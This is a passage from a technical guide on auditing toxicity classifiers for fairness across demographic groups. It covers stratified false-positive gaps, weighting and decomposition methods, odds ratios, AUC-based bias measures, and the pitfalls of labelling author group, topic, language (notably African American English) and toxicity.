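Each conditional gap defined earlier covers one stratum. A classifier satisfies conditional statistical parity or conditional equal opportunity only if the relevant gap is zero in every stratum.

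According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), Kamiran and colleagues first defined conditional statistical parity in 2013, to separate disparities explained by legitimate attributes from illegal discrimination. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) apply it to bail, where it means that courts should detain Black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions at equal rates. They call equal false positive rates "predictive equality", so an auditor may encounter that standard under a different name.

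In *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017) treat all these standards as cases of one general condition. They point out that if a classifier's scores have the same distribution for every group within a topic, the groups' flag rates for that topic will match at any threshold. But equal flag rates at a threshold of 0.8 don't guarantee equal rates at 0.7. They also define an approximate version, in which the difference between any two groups must stay below a chosen tolerance. Audits need a tolerance like this because no real classifier has exactly equal rates.

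### Choosing the weights

The gap was the same on every topic in the earlier examples, so the weights did not affect the combined gap. Suppose instead that the classifier treats group B slightly worse on everyday comments and much worse on the contested topic.

| Non-toxic comments | Group A wrote | Wrongly flagged | Group B wrote | Wrongly flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 800 | 16 (2%) | 300 | 9 (3%) | 1 point |
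| Contested topic | 200 | 24 (12%) | 700 | 126 (18%) | 6 points |
| All | 1,000 | 40 (4.0%) | 1,000 | 135 (13.5%) | 9.5 points |

Beutel and colleagues combine the gaps within strata in a weighted sum:

Stratified gap = Σᵥ wᵥ · [FPR_B(v) − FPR_A(v)],

where FPR_B(v) is group B's false positive rate on topic v and the weights wᵥ add up to 1. Group B is the focal group here, the one whose treatment the audit is about, and group A is the comparison group.

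| Weights | Everyday | Contested | Stratified gap | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B's mix | 30% | 70% | 4.5 points | How many more harmless comments does group B lose than it would at group A's error rates? |
| Group A's mix | 80% | 20% | 2.0 points | How many more would group A lose at group B's error rates? |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 3.5 points | How far apart are the groups on an average topic, however much anyone writes about it? |

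Counting confirms the figure for group B's mix. Out of every 1,000 comments, group B would lose 6 everyday comments and 84 contested ones at group A's error rates, or 90 in all. It actually loses 135, and the extra 45 per 1,000 equal the 4.5-point gap. Actuaries have long compared death rates this way. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) describes an 1844 paper in which the actuary Neison compared districts with different age structures. For an audit about what members of a group experience, the focal group's mix is the natural choice for the main result.

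Weighting topics by group A's mix gives a much smaller gap because group A seldom writes about the topic with the largest gap. A company that wanted a low figure would pick these weights, so the auditor should choose the weights before seeing the rates.

Beutel and colleagues recommend equal weights unless there is a strong reason to depart from them. However, equal weights make the result depend on how the auditor divides the comments into topics. If a topic model splits the contested topic into three, each with the same error rates as before, the equally weighted gap rises from 3.5 to 4.75 points, even though the classifier and the comments are unchanged. The other two figures stay the same. Equal weights therefore make more sense for a short list of languages, where each community might deserve to count equally, than for clusters from a topic model.

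An auditor can also weight the strata by their shares of all comments on the site. With equal numbers of comments from each group, the weights are 55% everyday and 45% contested, and the gap is 3.25 points. If group A wrote nine times as much as group B, the gap would be 2.25 points, close to the figure for group A's own mix, because site-wide weights mostly reflect what the larger group writes about.

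It is easy to weight the strata by the wrong group's mix. Beutel and colleagues define the gap as the rate for s = 1 minus the rate for s = 0, and offer P(A = a | s = 0), where A is the covariate, as the weight that matches the focal group's mix. If s = 1 is the focal group, as the order of subtraction suggests, that expression gives the comparison group's mix. This looks like a slip in the notation, but an auditor who copied it would report a gap of 2.0 points here instead of 4.5.

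The mix should also include only the comments used to calculate the rate, which for false positive rates are the harmless ones. If group B had also written 300 toxic comments on the contested topic, its mix over all comments would be 23% to 77%. That mix would give a gap of 4.8 points, which no longer matches the 45 lost comments.

Reporting a ratio avoids the choice of weights in this example. Group B's false positive rate is 1.5 times group A's on both topics, so dividing one weighted average by the other gives 1.5 with any weights, compared with a raw ratio of 3.4. When the ratio differs between topics, the weights matter again. The auditor should still divide one average rate by the other, as Beutel and colleagues do, rather than average the ratios, because a single topic on which the comparison group has almost no false positives can greatly distort an average of ratios. A ratio doesn't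 show the size of the harm, which here is one extra false positive per hundred non-toxic comments on everyday topics and six on the contested one.

### Splitting the raw gap

The stratified gap with group B's mix accounts for 4.5 of the 9.5 points in the raw gap. The other 5.0 are the composition effect. If aᵥ and bᵥ are the shares of each group's harmless comments on topic v, then

Raw gap = Σᵥ bᵥ · [FPR_B(v) − FPR_A(v)] + Σᵥ (bᵥ − aᵥ) · FPR_A(v).

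The second sum is (0.3 − 0.8) × 2 + (0.7 − 0.2) × 12 = 5.0 percentage points. Group A's false positive rate would rise by this amount, from 4.0% to 9.0%, if the group had group B's mix of topics and its rate within each topic stayed the same.

Economists use the same arithmetic, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study wage gaps. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) calls the part of a gap that differences in composition don't explain the "structure effect".

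The split depends on which group serves as the reference. If the first sum uses group A's topic mix, the second must use group B's error rates, and the 9.5-point gap divides into 2.0 points within topics and 7.5 from composition. The 2.5 points that move from the within-topic part to composition result from both causes together, because group B writes more about the topic on which the classifier treats it worst. In 1955 the demographer Kitagawa proposed using the average of the two mixes, which here gives 3.25 points within topics and 6.25 from composition.

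Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, found that the choice of reference group can change both the size and the sign of a part of the gap. In one set of intensive-care patients, men's death rate was 3.5 points above women's. With women as the reference group, differences in the patients' condition on admission accounted for 2.1 of those points. With men as the reference group, they accounted for −0.7, which was not distinguishable from zero. Across 139 subsets of the data, linear regression reversed at least one sign in 27, with 2 of these reversals significant at the 5% level. A pretrained neural network gave 76 reversals, 19 of them significant.

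Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both versions, and they distrust averages like Kitagawa's, which can hide the fact that the two versions have opposite signs. With two topics, the composition effect changes sign only if the contested topic is harder than everyday chat for one group and easier for the other, and the stratified gap changes sign only if group B does worse than group A on one topic and better on the other. Neither is true in the example, so the auditor can lead with 4.5 and 5.0 and give 2.0 and 7.5 in a note.

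### A common odds ratio

Medical researchers often summarise strata with the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio. The odds of a false flag are the number of harmless comments the classifier flags divided by the number it doesn't. For each topic, let p and q be group B's flagged and unflagged harmless comments, r and s group A's, and N the total. Then

Common odds ratio = Σ (p · s / N) ÷ Σ (q · r / N).

Everyday comments contribute 9 × 784 / 1,100 = 6.4 to the numerator and 291 × 16 / 1,100 = 4.2 to the denominator. The contested topic contributes 24.6 and 15.3. Dividing the two sums gives a combined odds ratio of 1.59, compared with 3.75 when the auditor ignores topic.

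*When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026), a study of AI question answering, shows the same kind of drop in real data from a test of an answer-selection rule on six datasets. The odds ratio fell from 5.04 when pooled to 3.39 with the Mantel–Haenszel method, because the rule selected more answers, and selected them more accurately, in a medical domain where accuracy was already high.

The accompanying test works out how many of group B's harmless comments the classifier would flag if group made no difference within a topic. In all it flagged 25 of the 1,100 everyday comments and 150 of the 900 contested ones. Group B's proportional share of those flags is 6.8 plus 116.7, or 123.5, but the actual number is 135. Each topic adds

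(flagged × unflagged × group A's total × group B's total) ÷ (N² · (N − 1))

to the variance, which comes to 26.5, for a standard deviation of 5.1. The excess of 11.5 is about 2.2 standard deviations, and chance would produce one at least that large, in either direction, about 2.5% of the time.

The drop from 3.75 to 1.59 is not a reliable measure of the composition effect, because combining topics can change an odds ratio even when both groups have the same mix of topics. Suppose a classifier catches 20% of group A's toxic comments and 50% of group B's on one topic, and 50% and 80% on another, and each group's toxic comments are split evenly between the two topics. The gap is 30 percentage points on each topic and 30 points overall, but the odds ratio is 4 on each topic and 3.4 overall. Keiding and Clayton trace this property, called noncollapsibility, to Simpson's 1951 paper, which is better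 known for Simpson's paradox.

Logistic regression extends the approach to several covariates at once, such as topic, comment length and month, when a table would have too many cells. With one covariate the model is

log odds of a flag = β₀ + β₁ · (group B) + β₂ · (contested) + β₃ · (group B and contested).

The last term, the interaction, lets the group difference vary between topics. Without it, the model fits a single odds ratio for all topics, which here would again be about 1.59. Including it gives odds ratios of 1.52 for everyday comments and 1.61 for the contested topic, so β₃ is only 0.06. But the gap in percentage points is six times as large on one topic as on the other, so an auditor who relied on β₃ alone could wrongly conclude that group B fares equally badly on both. Auditors should therefore convert the model's predictions to false positive rates before reporting them.

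### When topics point in opposite directions

Suppose group B's false positive rate on the contested topic were 8%, below group A's 12%, with everything else as before. The gaps are then +1 point on everyday comments and −4 points on the contested topic. The stratified gap is zero with group A's mix, −1.5 points with equal weights, and −2.5 points with group B's mix. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is 0.81, which looks like mild leniency towards group B. None of these combined figures shows that the classifier wrongly flags group B's everyday comments at 1.5 times group A's rate.

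A nineteenth-century table that Keiding and Clayton reproduce shows this in real data. The Danish statistician Westergaard counted 341 deaths among the country's doctors between 1815 and 1870. There would have been 301 at the death rates of Danish men of the same ages, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. When he used separate death rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, the expected number rose to 392, and doctors looked healthy. But this comparison still combined fewer deaths than expected in Copenhagen (108 against 156) with more than expected in the countryside (74 against 53).

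Mantel and Haenszel thought it was usually untenable to assume the same relative risk in every stratum, and they didn't want their method to depend on that assumption. Keiding and Clayton reply that in practice it does, since an average of odds ratios means little unless the ratios are roughly equal. The Mantel-Haenszel test has a related weakness, because it adds up the excesses and shortfalls in flags across topics, so an excess on one topic offsets a shortfall on another.

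An older test squares each topic's result before adding them, so positive and negative differences don't cancel. But the statistician Cochran judged it poor at detecting a difference that has the same direction in most topics. An auditor can run both tests, or test whether the interaction in the regression is zero.

The methods above assume that the auditor already knows which subgroups to examine. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) presents an algorithm that searches the covariates for subgroups in which a model's performance changes. The algorithm handles continuous covariates, such as comment length, without cutting them into bands. Such a search will also find differences due to chance, so the auditor should check any findings on new comments.

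### Comparing a group with everyone

A site with twenty groups has 190 pairs to compare. Pfohl and colleagues instead compare each group with the whole population, after reweighting the population to match the group's mix:

T = performance on the group − performance on the population, reweighted to the group's mix.

To apply this to false positive rates, the auditor weights each harmless comment by the probability that a comment on its topic comes from group B. The weight is 300/1,100, or 0.27, for everyday comments and 700/900, or 0.78, for contested ones. After weighting, the mix is 30% everyday and 70% contested, as in group B. The classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of all harmless everyday comments and 16.7% of contested ones, so the reweighted rate is 12.35%. Group B's own rate is 13.5%, so T is 1.15 points.

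This is the Mantel–Haenszel excess of 11.5 comments divided by group B's 1,000 comments. It is much smaller than the stratified gap of 4.5 points because the method compares group B with a population that includes group B, which wrote most of the contested comments. The larger a group's share of a topic, the more T understates the gap, so T values for a large and a small group aren't comparable. T is better for testing whether any difference remains than for measuring its size.

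The method's main advantage is that it doesn't need a table, because a model can estimate the probability of group membership from many covariates, including continuous ones. The weights also stay between 0 and 1. Reweighting the group to match the population instead requires dividing by that probability, which can give a few comments very large weights. For comparing two groups directly, Pfohl and colleagues describe a scheme by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky that gives most weight to topics both groups write about. Under this scheme, the gap in the example is 3.1 points.

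### Scores without a threshold

Borkan and colleagues designed their measures for cases where a site uses the scores to sort comments for moderators, or where a vendor may not know what threshold its customers will set. Three of the five measures are based on the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that the classifier ranks every pair correctly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The "background" is every comment outside the group under study.

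- **Subgroup AUC** takes both comments from the group. A low value means that the classifier can't tell toxic from harmless within the group.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background comments with the group's harmless ones. A low value means that the group's harmless comments score too high, so false positives are likely.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background comments with the group's toxic ones. A low value means that the group's toxic comments score too low, so the classifier is likely to miss them.

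The first version of Perspective's toxicity model had a Subgroup AUC of 0.98 on test sentences containing the word "homosexual", which means it separated the toxic ones from the harmless ones well. But its BPSN AUC was only 0.43, so more often than not it scored the harmless ones above toxic sentences about other groups.

To hold topic fixed, the auditor computes the three AUCs using only comments on one topic, from both the group and the background. Pooling topics can distort the AUCs badly. Suppose a classifier scores everyday comments 0.1 if harmless and 0.5 if toxic, and comments on the contested topic 0.6 if harmless and 0.9 if toxic, regardless of who wrote them. Within each topic, all three AUCs are 1 for both groups. But 70% of group B's harmless comments score 0.6, and if toxic comments follow the same topic mix as harmless ones, 80% of group A's toxic comments score 0.5. The classifier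 therefore misorders 56% of the pairs made up of a harmless group B comment and a toxic group A comment, so the pooled BPSN AUC is 0.44 for group B, compared with 0.94 for group A.

A pooled AUC includes pairs from different topics, so it isn't an average of the AUCs within topics, and the auditor can't split it into two parts as they can the raw gap. The auditor should report each topic's AUC and, if a single figure is necessary, average the AUCs using the same weights as for error rates. The auditor should still report the pooled AUC, which in this example correctly shows that no single threshold will work for both topics.

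AUCs miss some differences even within a topic. If a group's scores are all a little too high, but not high enough to change the order of toxic and harmless comments, the AUCs stay near 1. Borkan and colleagues detect such shifts with two other measures, the Average Equality Gaps, one for toxic comments and one for harmless ones. Each is the probability that a comment from the group outscores a background comment with the same true label, minus one half. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 is ideal. In one of their simulations, a small upward shift left every AUC at 0.99 or above but made both gaps 0.42. Neither gap measures how many harmless comments cross the threshold that a site uses.

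### What to investigate next

The auditor now has a raw gap, a stratified gap and a rate for each group in each stratum, and the pattern across them suggests where to look for a cause. The table applies only if there are enough comments to distinguish a real gap from chance.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw and stratified gaps in the same direction | The classifier makes more mistakes on one group's comments even on the same topic. Topic mix may add to the gap or reduce it. | Find the topics that contribute most to the weighted sum. Within them, read wrongly flagged comments from both groups and look for dialect, reclaimed slurs and identity terms. Check whether raters made the same mistakes. |
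| Raw gap only | One group writes more about topics on which the classifier does badly with everyone. | Find out why those topics have high error rates and whether more training data would help. Reconsider whether topic is a fair control, and whether the strata are so fine that they also hold dialect fixed. |
| Stratified gap only | Topic mix offsets worse treatment within topics. Ritov and colleagues think that exact cancellation is rare, but a partial offset can still make a gap look negligible. | Look for causes as in the first row. Estimate what the raw gap would become if the group's topics changed, for example during an election. |
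| Opposite signs in different strata | The classifier makes more mistakes on one group's comments on some topics and on the other group's elsewhere. | Report each stratum separately and don't rely on any average. Check whether a topic combines different kinds of comment, such as news discussion and personal insults, and split it if so. |

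## Getting labels for group, topic, language and toxicity

The calculations so far require knowing the demographic group of each comment's author, the comment's topic and language, and whether it is really toxic. Platforms rarely record more than a guess at the language. The auditor has to collect or predict the rest, and every method makes more mistakes on some comments than on others, which can change the measured gap between groups.

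### Author group

The most direct way to get group labels is to ask people which group they belong to. The survey data that Sap and colleagues used contains 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 people who gave their race and Twitter handle. But only 374 of them were African American. All 4,132 had also agreed to let researchers read their accounts, so they may write differently from other people.

Most audits of AAE instead use the dialect model from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016). The model has data on the racial composition of neighbourhoods but not on any individual's race. It learns which words are common in different kinds of neighbourhood, as follows.

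1. The researchers took US tweets from 2013 that carried a location. They dropped retweets, tweets with links and accounts with 1,000 or more followers, which left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million people.
2. They looked up the census area each tweet came from, typically home to 600 to 3,000 people, and noted the shares of Black, white, Hispanic and Asian residents. They averaged these shares over each person's tweets.
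3. The model gives each of the four census categories its own vocabulary and assigns every word of every tweet to one category.
4. It goes through all the words 300 times, reassigning each one in the light of the others.
5. A tweet's AAE probability is the share of its words that end up in the African American category, averaged over the last 50 rounds.

In step 4, the probability that word w in tweet m belongs to category k is proportional to

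(N_wk + β/V) / (N_k + β) × (N_mk + α·π_k) / (N_m + α).

The first fraction measures how typical the word is of the category. N_wk is how often the word currently belongs to category k, N_k is the number of words in that category, V is the size of the vocabulary and β is a smoothing constant. The second fraction combines the rest of the tweet with the author's neighbourhood. N_m is the number of other words in the tweet, N_mk is how many of them belong to category k, and π_k is that category's share of the neighbourhood. The researchers set α to 10, so the neighbourhood counts as much as ten extra words, and their average tweet had only about nine words. The same short tweet can therefore get different AAE probabilities when posted from different neighbourhoods. For new tweets, the researchers gave every category the same starting weight, so the probabilities depend only on the words.

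The model picks up real features of AAE. Blodgett and colleagues checked 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "sholl" for "sure", and 30 of them were at least as common in the African American category as elsewhere. The model rated some people at least 80% likely to use African American-aligned words, and habitual "be" was 12 times as common in their tweets as in the matching white-aligned set.

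The model is a much weaker measure of race. In the survey data, Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between a tweet's AAE probability and its author being African American. The model misses Black authors when they write standard English and includes other people who write in AAE. The write-up of an audit that uses the model should therefore say that the audit compares dialects.

The model can also fail on text unlike the tweets it learned from. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three AAE speakers to check web pages that the model had classed as AAE. The speakers found AAE features in 44.7% of the pages to which the model gave a 50% to 60% probability of being AAE, but in 23.0% of those above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Raising the threshold, the usual remedy for doubtful labels, would have lowered the share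 of pages with AAE features in this sample.

Researchers also disagree on the threshold. Ghimire kept only tweets with a probability above 80%, while *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) gave each text its most probable category, however low the probability. Whichever rule an auditor picks, speakers of the dialect should read a sample of the texts it selects.

A third approach is to infer group from an author's name, photo or biography. Blodgett and colleagues decided against using names because many on Twitter are obviously not real. Inference also raises privacy objections, because the author never agreed to it and a stored list of guesses about who is gay or Muslim could do serious harm if it leaked. EU data protection law puts special limits on data that reveals ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation. An auditor who goes ahead should get legal advice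 first, publish only group totals and delete the individual guesses afterwards. For sexual orientation and religion, anything but self-report is hard to justify, because a wrong or exposed label can endanger someone.

### Target group

Borkan and colleagues labeled target groups in the dataset now known as Civil Comments by showing crowd workers a comment and asking multiple-choice questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" This catches references without an obvious keyword, such as "people who do not believe in any god".

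These labels record which group a comment mentions, but the comment may attack someone else. A comment that insults a politician for supporting gay marriage mentions gay people, but it attacks the politician. An auditor studying missed abuse against a group also needs to ask whom each comment attacks.

A keyword list is easy to use and anyone can repeat the search, but it misses indirect references and matches words used in other senses, such as "black coffee" or "a straight answer". These false matches are mostly harmless comments that no classifier would flag, so they lower the group's measured false positive rate. A list weighted towards slurs raises it.

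### Topic

There are four common ways to label topic.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Human coding | People read each comment and choose a topic from a written scheme | Cost, and coders may misread a dialect they don't know |
| Keywords | A comment that contains a listed word belongs to the topic | Misses comments that use other words, including slang |
| Structural topic model | Software finds words that tend to occur together, and lets recorded facts such as the date affect how common each topic is | Short comments give it little to work with, and topics can turn out to be dialects |
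| Language-model labelling | A large language model reads the comment and picks from the auditor's list | Answers can change with the prompt or the model version |

A language model is probably now the best starting point for labelling a large audit, since it can follow a written scheme and label comments that contain no keyword. The auditor should still have people code a few hundred comments from each group and compare their labels with the model's separately for each group. An overall accuracy of 90% could mean 95% for one group and 75% for another, and errors that differ between groups can create a false gap or hide a real one.

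A structural topic model can take each author's group as an input, but an auditor should leave it out. If group is included, the model uses it to help estimate the topic, so the same ambiguous comment may be assigned to different topics depending on who wrote it.

Where the site's structure allows it, a simpler option is to label each comment's topic by the article or forum thread it appeared under. This label doesn't depend on the comment's wording, but it can be wrong when the discussion moves to another subject.

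The auditor has to choose the number of topics by judgement, because no formula gives the right one. Statistical measures of how well a topic model predicts unseen text often favour more topics than a person can tell apart, and very fine topics start to hold dialect fixed, as explained earlier. The auditor can fit models with, say, 10, 20 and 40 topics, read the top words and about 20 comments from each topic, and keep the smallest number that separates subjects on which the classifier's overall error rate clearly differs. Each topic also needs enough comments from both groups. The auditor should settle the number before computing any gap, and then also report the stratified gap with half and twice as many topics to show whether its sign depends on this choice.

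### Language

Automatic language identifiers label most text by language, usually from short sequences of letters. They work well on edited prose but much less well on the kind of text that toxicity classifiers score. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested eight of them. On a measure that combines missed and wrong identifications, ConLID, one of the newest, scored 94.1 out of 100 on professionally translated sentences and 59.2 on tweets.

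Laurie Burchell, who builds language identification tools, advises "extreme suspicion" of their labels for texts under five to seven words. For very short texts and closely related varieties, the text alone often can't determine a single correct label, according to *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026).

Current language identifiers rarely identify both languages in a sentence that mixes two, which is known as code-switching. Ojo and colleagues gave the tools two guesses for each such sentence. The best result for any language pair was for Basque and Spanish, with both languages correct in 16% of sentences. No tool reached 1% for English and Hindi. In roughly half of the sentences, the tools found only one of the two languages, with a strong bias towards dominant ones such as English. An audit that uses these labels may put much of its mixed Hindi and English text in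 the English stratum, so mixed text should be a separate stratum, with people checking a sample.

Discarding non-English text is a routine first step, but it causes the most serious error in an audit of AAE. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, ran four language identifiers on 20,000 tweets, half AAE-like and half white-aligned according to the dialect model. They compared tweets of similar length because short tweets are harder to identify. Nearly all the tweets were in English.

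| Identifier | AAE-like tweets recognised as English, up to 5 words | White-aligned tweets, up to 5 words | Gap, up to 5 words | Gap, over 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's own | 54.0% | 73.7% | 19.7 points | −3.0 points |
| IBM Watson | 62.8% | 77.9% | 15.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6% | 94.2% | 6.6 points | 0.4 points |
| langid.py | 68.0% | 70.8% | 2.8 points | 3.6 points |

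The open-source tool langid.py classified "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. The gap in language identification mostly disappears in long tweets, but 42% of the AAE-like tweets in the full collection had five words or fewer.

An English-only filter therefore tends to remove the comments that a toxicity classifier is likely to handle worst, which can make the classifier look more accurate than it is. Suppose a group writes 1,000 harmless comments in AAE. The classifier wrongly flags 30% of the 300 that are strongly dialectal and 10% of the other 700, so its false positive rate for the group is 16%. If the filter discards half of the strongly dialectal comments, the measured rate falls to 13.5%.

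Current tools probably still do this, although the evidence is weaker than for the older ones. Deas and colleagues tested a fastText identifier that AI developers use to select English training data, and it rated AAE web pages as less likely to be English than pages in white mainstream English. But they chose the pages with the dialect model, which did badly when they checked it on web text, and the AAE pages were shorter on average. The DIVERS-Bench tests don't separate AAE from other English.

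In 2016, Blodgett and colleagues proposed a correction for tweets that langid.py classifies as non-English. They relabel such a tweet as English if their dialect model attributes at least 90% of it to African American, white or Hispanic vocabulary. This raised the share of AAE-like tweets recognised as English from 80.1% to 99.5%. The result is somewhat circular because they used the same model to select the test tweets and correct their labels, so it doesn't show what happens to AAE that the model fails to recognise. It is safer to read a random sample of the comments classified as non-English before discarding any. In the 2016 study, only 3 of 300 tweets that the tools had classified as non-English were clearly in another language.

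### Toxicity

Toxicity labels usually come from crowd workers who see only the text. Sap and colleagues examined the labels in two Twitter datasets often used to train classifiers. The more a tweet resembled African American English (AAE), the more likely it was to be labeled "offensive" in one dataset (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the other (0.35).

These correlations could mean that raters misjudged the dialect or that the AAE tweets in these datasets were in fact more offensive. To separate the two explanations, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets from both datasets. They divided crowd workers into three sets and collected five ratings per tweet from each. One set saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect and was told to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. The third was told to consider the author's likely race directly.

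| AAE tweets that workers rated as | Tweet only | Told likely dialect | Told to consider likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to someone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to the worker | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Telling workers the dialect reduced the number of "offensive to someone" ratings by more than a fifth. Its effect on whether the workers themselves were offended was not statistically significant, but the effect of the race instructions was.

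The experiment shows that the labels depend on what raters know about the author, but not which set of labels is correct, because there was no independent standard. Three-quarters of the raters were white, and some may have given milder ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that raters who see only the text will call some AAE offensive that similar raters would accept if they knew about the author.

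Comparing groups within topics can't correct errors in these labels. Suppose that on one topic each group writes 900 harmless comments and 100 toxic ones. The classifier wrongly flags 18 of group A's harmless comments, or 2%. Raters mistake 100 of group B's harmless jokes for abuse, and the classifier, trained on similar labels, flags all 100 of them and 16 of the group's other 800 harmless comments.

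| Group B | According to the raters | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments | 800 | 900 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 16 | 116 |
| False positive rate | 2.0% | 12.9% |

The audit reports no gap on this topic, although the real gap is 10.9 points. It also counts the 100 jokes as correctly detected abuse. If raters make the same mistake on every topic, the measured stratified gap is also zero, because holding topic fixed determines which comments the auditor compares but doesn't correct their labels.

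### When raters disagree

One remedy is to ask people from the group concerned to rate the posts. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected six ratings for each of 6,822 posts about eight groups, three from members of the group discussed and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asian people. An audit that uses outsiders' labels could therefore understate the false positive rate for some groups and overstate it for others. A language model wrote the posts, so the disagreement rate may be different for real users' posts on a live site.

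Group members don't always agree with each other either. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 people to judge posts containing a slur that their own community had reclaimed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, they scored 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. The researchers picked hard cases, using the slur and an automatic toxicity score, and the raters came from AI research networks. But a false positive gap is likely to arise in such cases, and many of them may have no single correct label.

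This disagreement isn't visible in most datasets. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, reports that more than half include no information about who the raters were. Many settle disagreements by majority vote, and nine drop the disputed texts, which would remove many reclaimed slurs from the test. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists toxicity datasets that do record raters' backgrounds, including one with separate pools of African American and LGBTQ raters. An auditor who has individual ratings should compute the gap twice, once using the majority label from all raters and once using the majority label from raters who belong to the group. If the two results differ, the auditor should report that the gap depends on which raters' labels are used.

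Language models can label a million comments in a day, but the 2025 evidence on using them in place of raters is discouraging. Suvarna and colleagues tested several AI moderation tools, including OpenAI's moderation service and a general-purpose model, and found that they matched group members' labels 63.6% of the time on average. About 40% of the posts were toxic, so a tool that labeled every post harmless would have scored roughly 60%. Newer models may well do better.

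Some researchers ask a model to rate a comment as a person of a stated background would, as in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025). The result is the model's estimate of the group's views, which needs checking against real members. Models can also make mistakes with the dialect itself. *Analysis of LLM as a grammatical feature tagger for African American English* (2025) compared models and found them promising at spotting habitual "be" and double negatives, but unrelated features of the text affected their answers.

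If the classifier under audit learned from a language model's labels, and the auditor labels comments with the same model or a closely related one, the auditor's labels and the classifier will share mistakes, as in the example with the raters. An auditor can use a model to label the comments first, but group members should also label a random sample of those comments, including some that the model labeled harmless.

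### Which comments to label

Labelling is expensive, so auditors label only a sample, and how they draw it can change the false positive rate more than any difference between groups does. One classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of non-offensive AAE tweets in a dataset whose collectors had started from a list of 1,000 hate speech terms. Raters judged 83% of the tweets in that dataset offensive or hateful, whereas 8% of comments in Civil Comments are toxic. The 46.3% is therefore the rate for harmless tweets that resemble hate speech, and the rate for everyday AAE tweets is probably lower.

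In a made-up example, two groups each write 10,000 harmless comments and the classifier wrongly flags 300 from each, so the true rate is 3% for both.

| How the auditor draws the sample | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 300 of 10,000 (3%) | 300 of 10,000 (3%) |
| In proportion to views | 3,000 of 100,000 views (3%) | 6,000 of 100,000 views (6%) |
| Only comments scoring above 0.5 | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 300 of 1,500 (20%) |
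| Only comments that users reported | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |

Sampling by views instead measures how much harmless reading material the classifier affects. Here group B's wrongly flagged comments happen to be its popular ones. The figure can be misleading on a site that hides flagged comments, because those comments then get few views.

Sampling by score inflates both rates because it leaves out low-scoring comments, which the classifier would not flag. It also makes group B look better treated, but only because more of its harmless comments score between 0.5 and the threshold. User reports are the least reliable basis for sampling. In the table, users report group B's harmless comments four times as often, including many mild ones that the classifier rightly passes. This hostility from users makes the classifier look lenient towards group B.

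A purely random sample is safe but inefficient, because few of its comments will be flagged. The usual approach is to take more comments from the high-scoring range, record each comment's chance of selection, and weight it by the inverse of that chance. Deas and colleagues similarly oversampled pages with high AAE probabilities when they checked the dialect model. Based on their published figures, the estimated share of pages with real AAE features is about 34% from a plain average over the sample and about 42% when each probability range is weighted by its true size. Weighting can't correct a sample of user reports, because nobody knows the chance that a given comment gets reported, but reports are still useful for finding examples to read.

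Borkan and colleagues used models to preselect some of the comments in Civil Comments for identity labelling, so that raters would see enough identity content. Among the comments the raters labelled, 28.4% of those that mention gay people are toxic, compared with 13.7% of those that mention women. Because of the preselection, these rates may not hold for all comments on the sites.

### One word list for everything

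The same words often determine which comments are selected, which group and topic they are assigned to, and whether they are labeled toxic. In the data that Sap and colleagues studied, a tweet could be collected because it contained the n-word, classified as AAE partly because of that word, and labeled "offensive" because of it too. This overlap produces some of the correlation between AAE and offensiveness, regardless of what the raters think of the dialect. If the auditor then defines a topic such as "race" with keywords that include the same word, almost all the comments in that stratum will be disputed cases.

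The best protection is to take each label from a different kind of evidence. Group can come from self-report, topic from the article or thread, and toxicity from raters who see the conversation. When that isn't possible, the auditor can delete the shared words from the text, assign group and topic again, and check whether the gap remains. If it disappears, the word list may have produced it.

### When group labels are missing

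Even a good survey leaves many authors without a group label. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) tested how missing labels affect an audit's conclusions, using census data rather than text. Each simulated audit ended with a recommendation of one of several methods for reducing bias in a prediction model. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels from those methods changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed, which also changed the sampled data, changed it in 53.8%. Tomar concludes that auditors should publish such a baseline beside their results, so that readers can tell the effect of missing data from ordinary noise.

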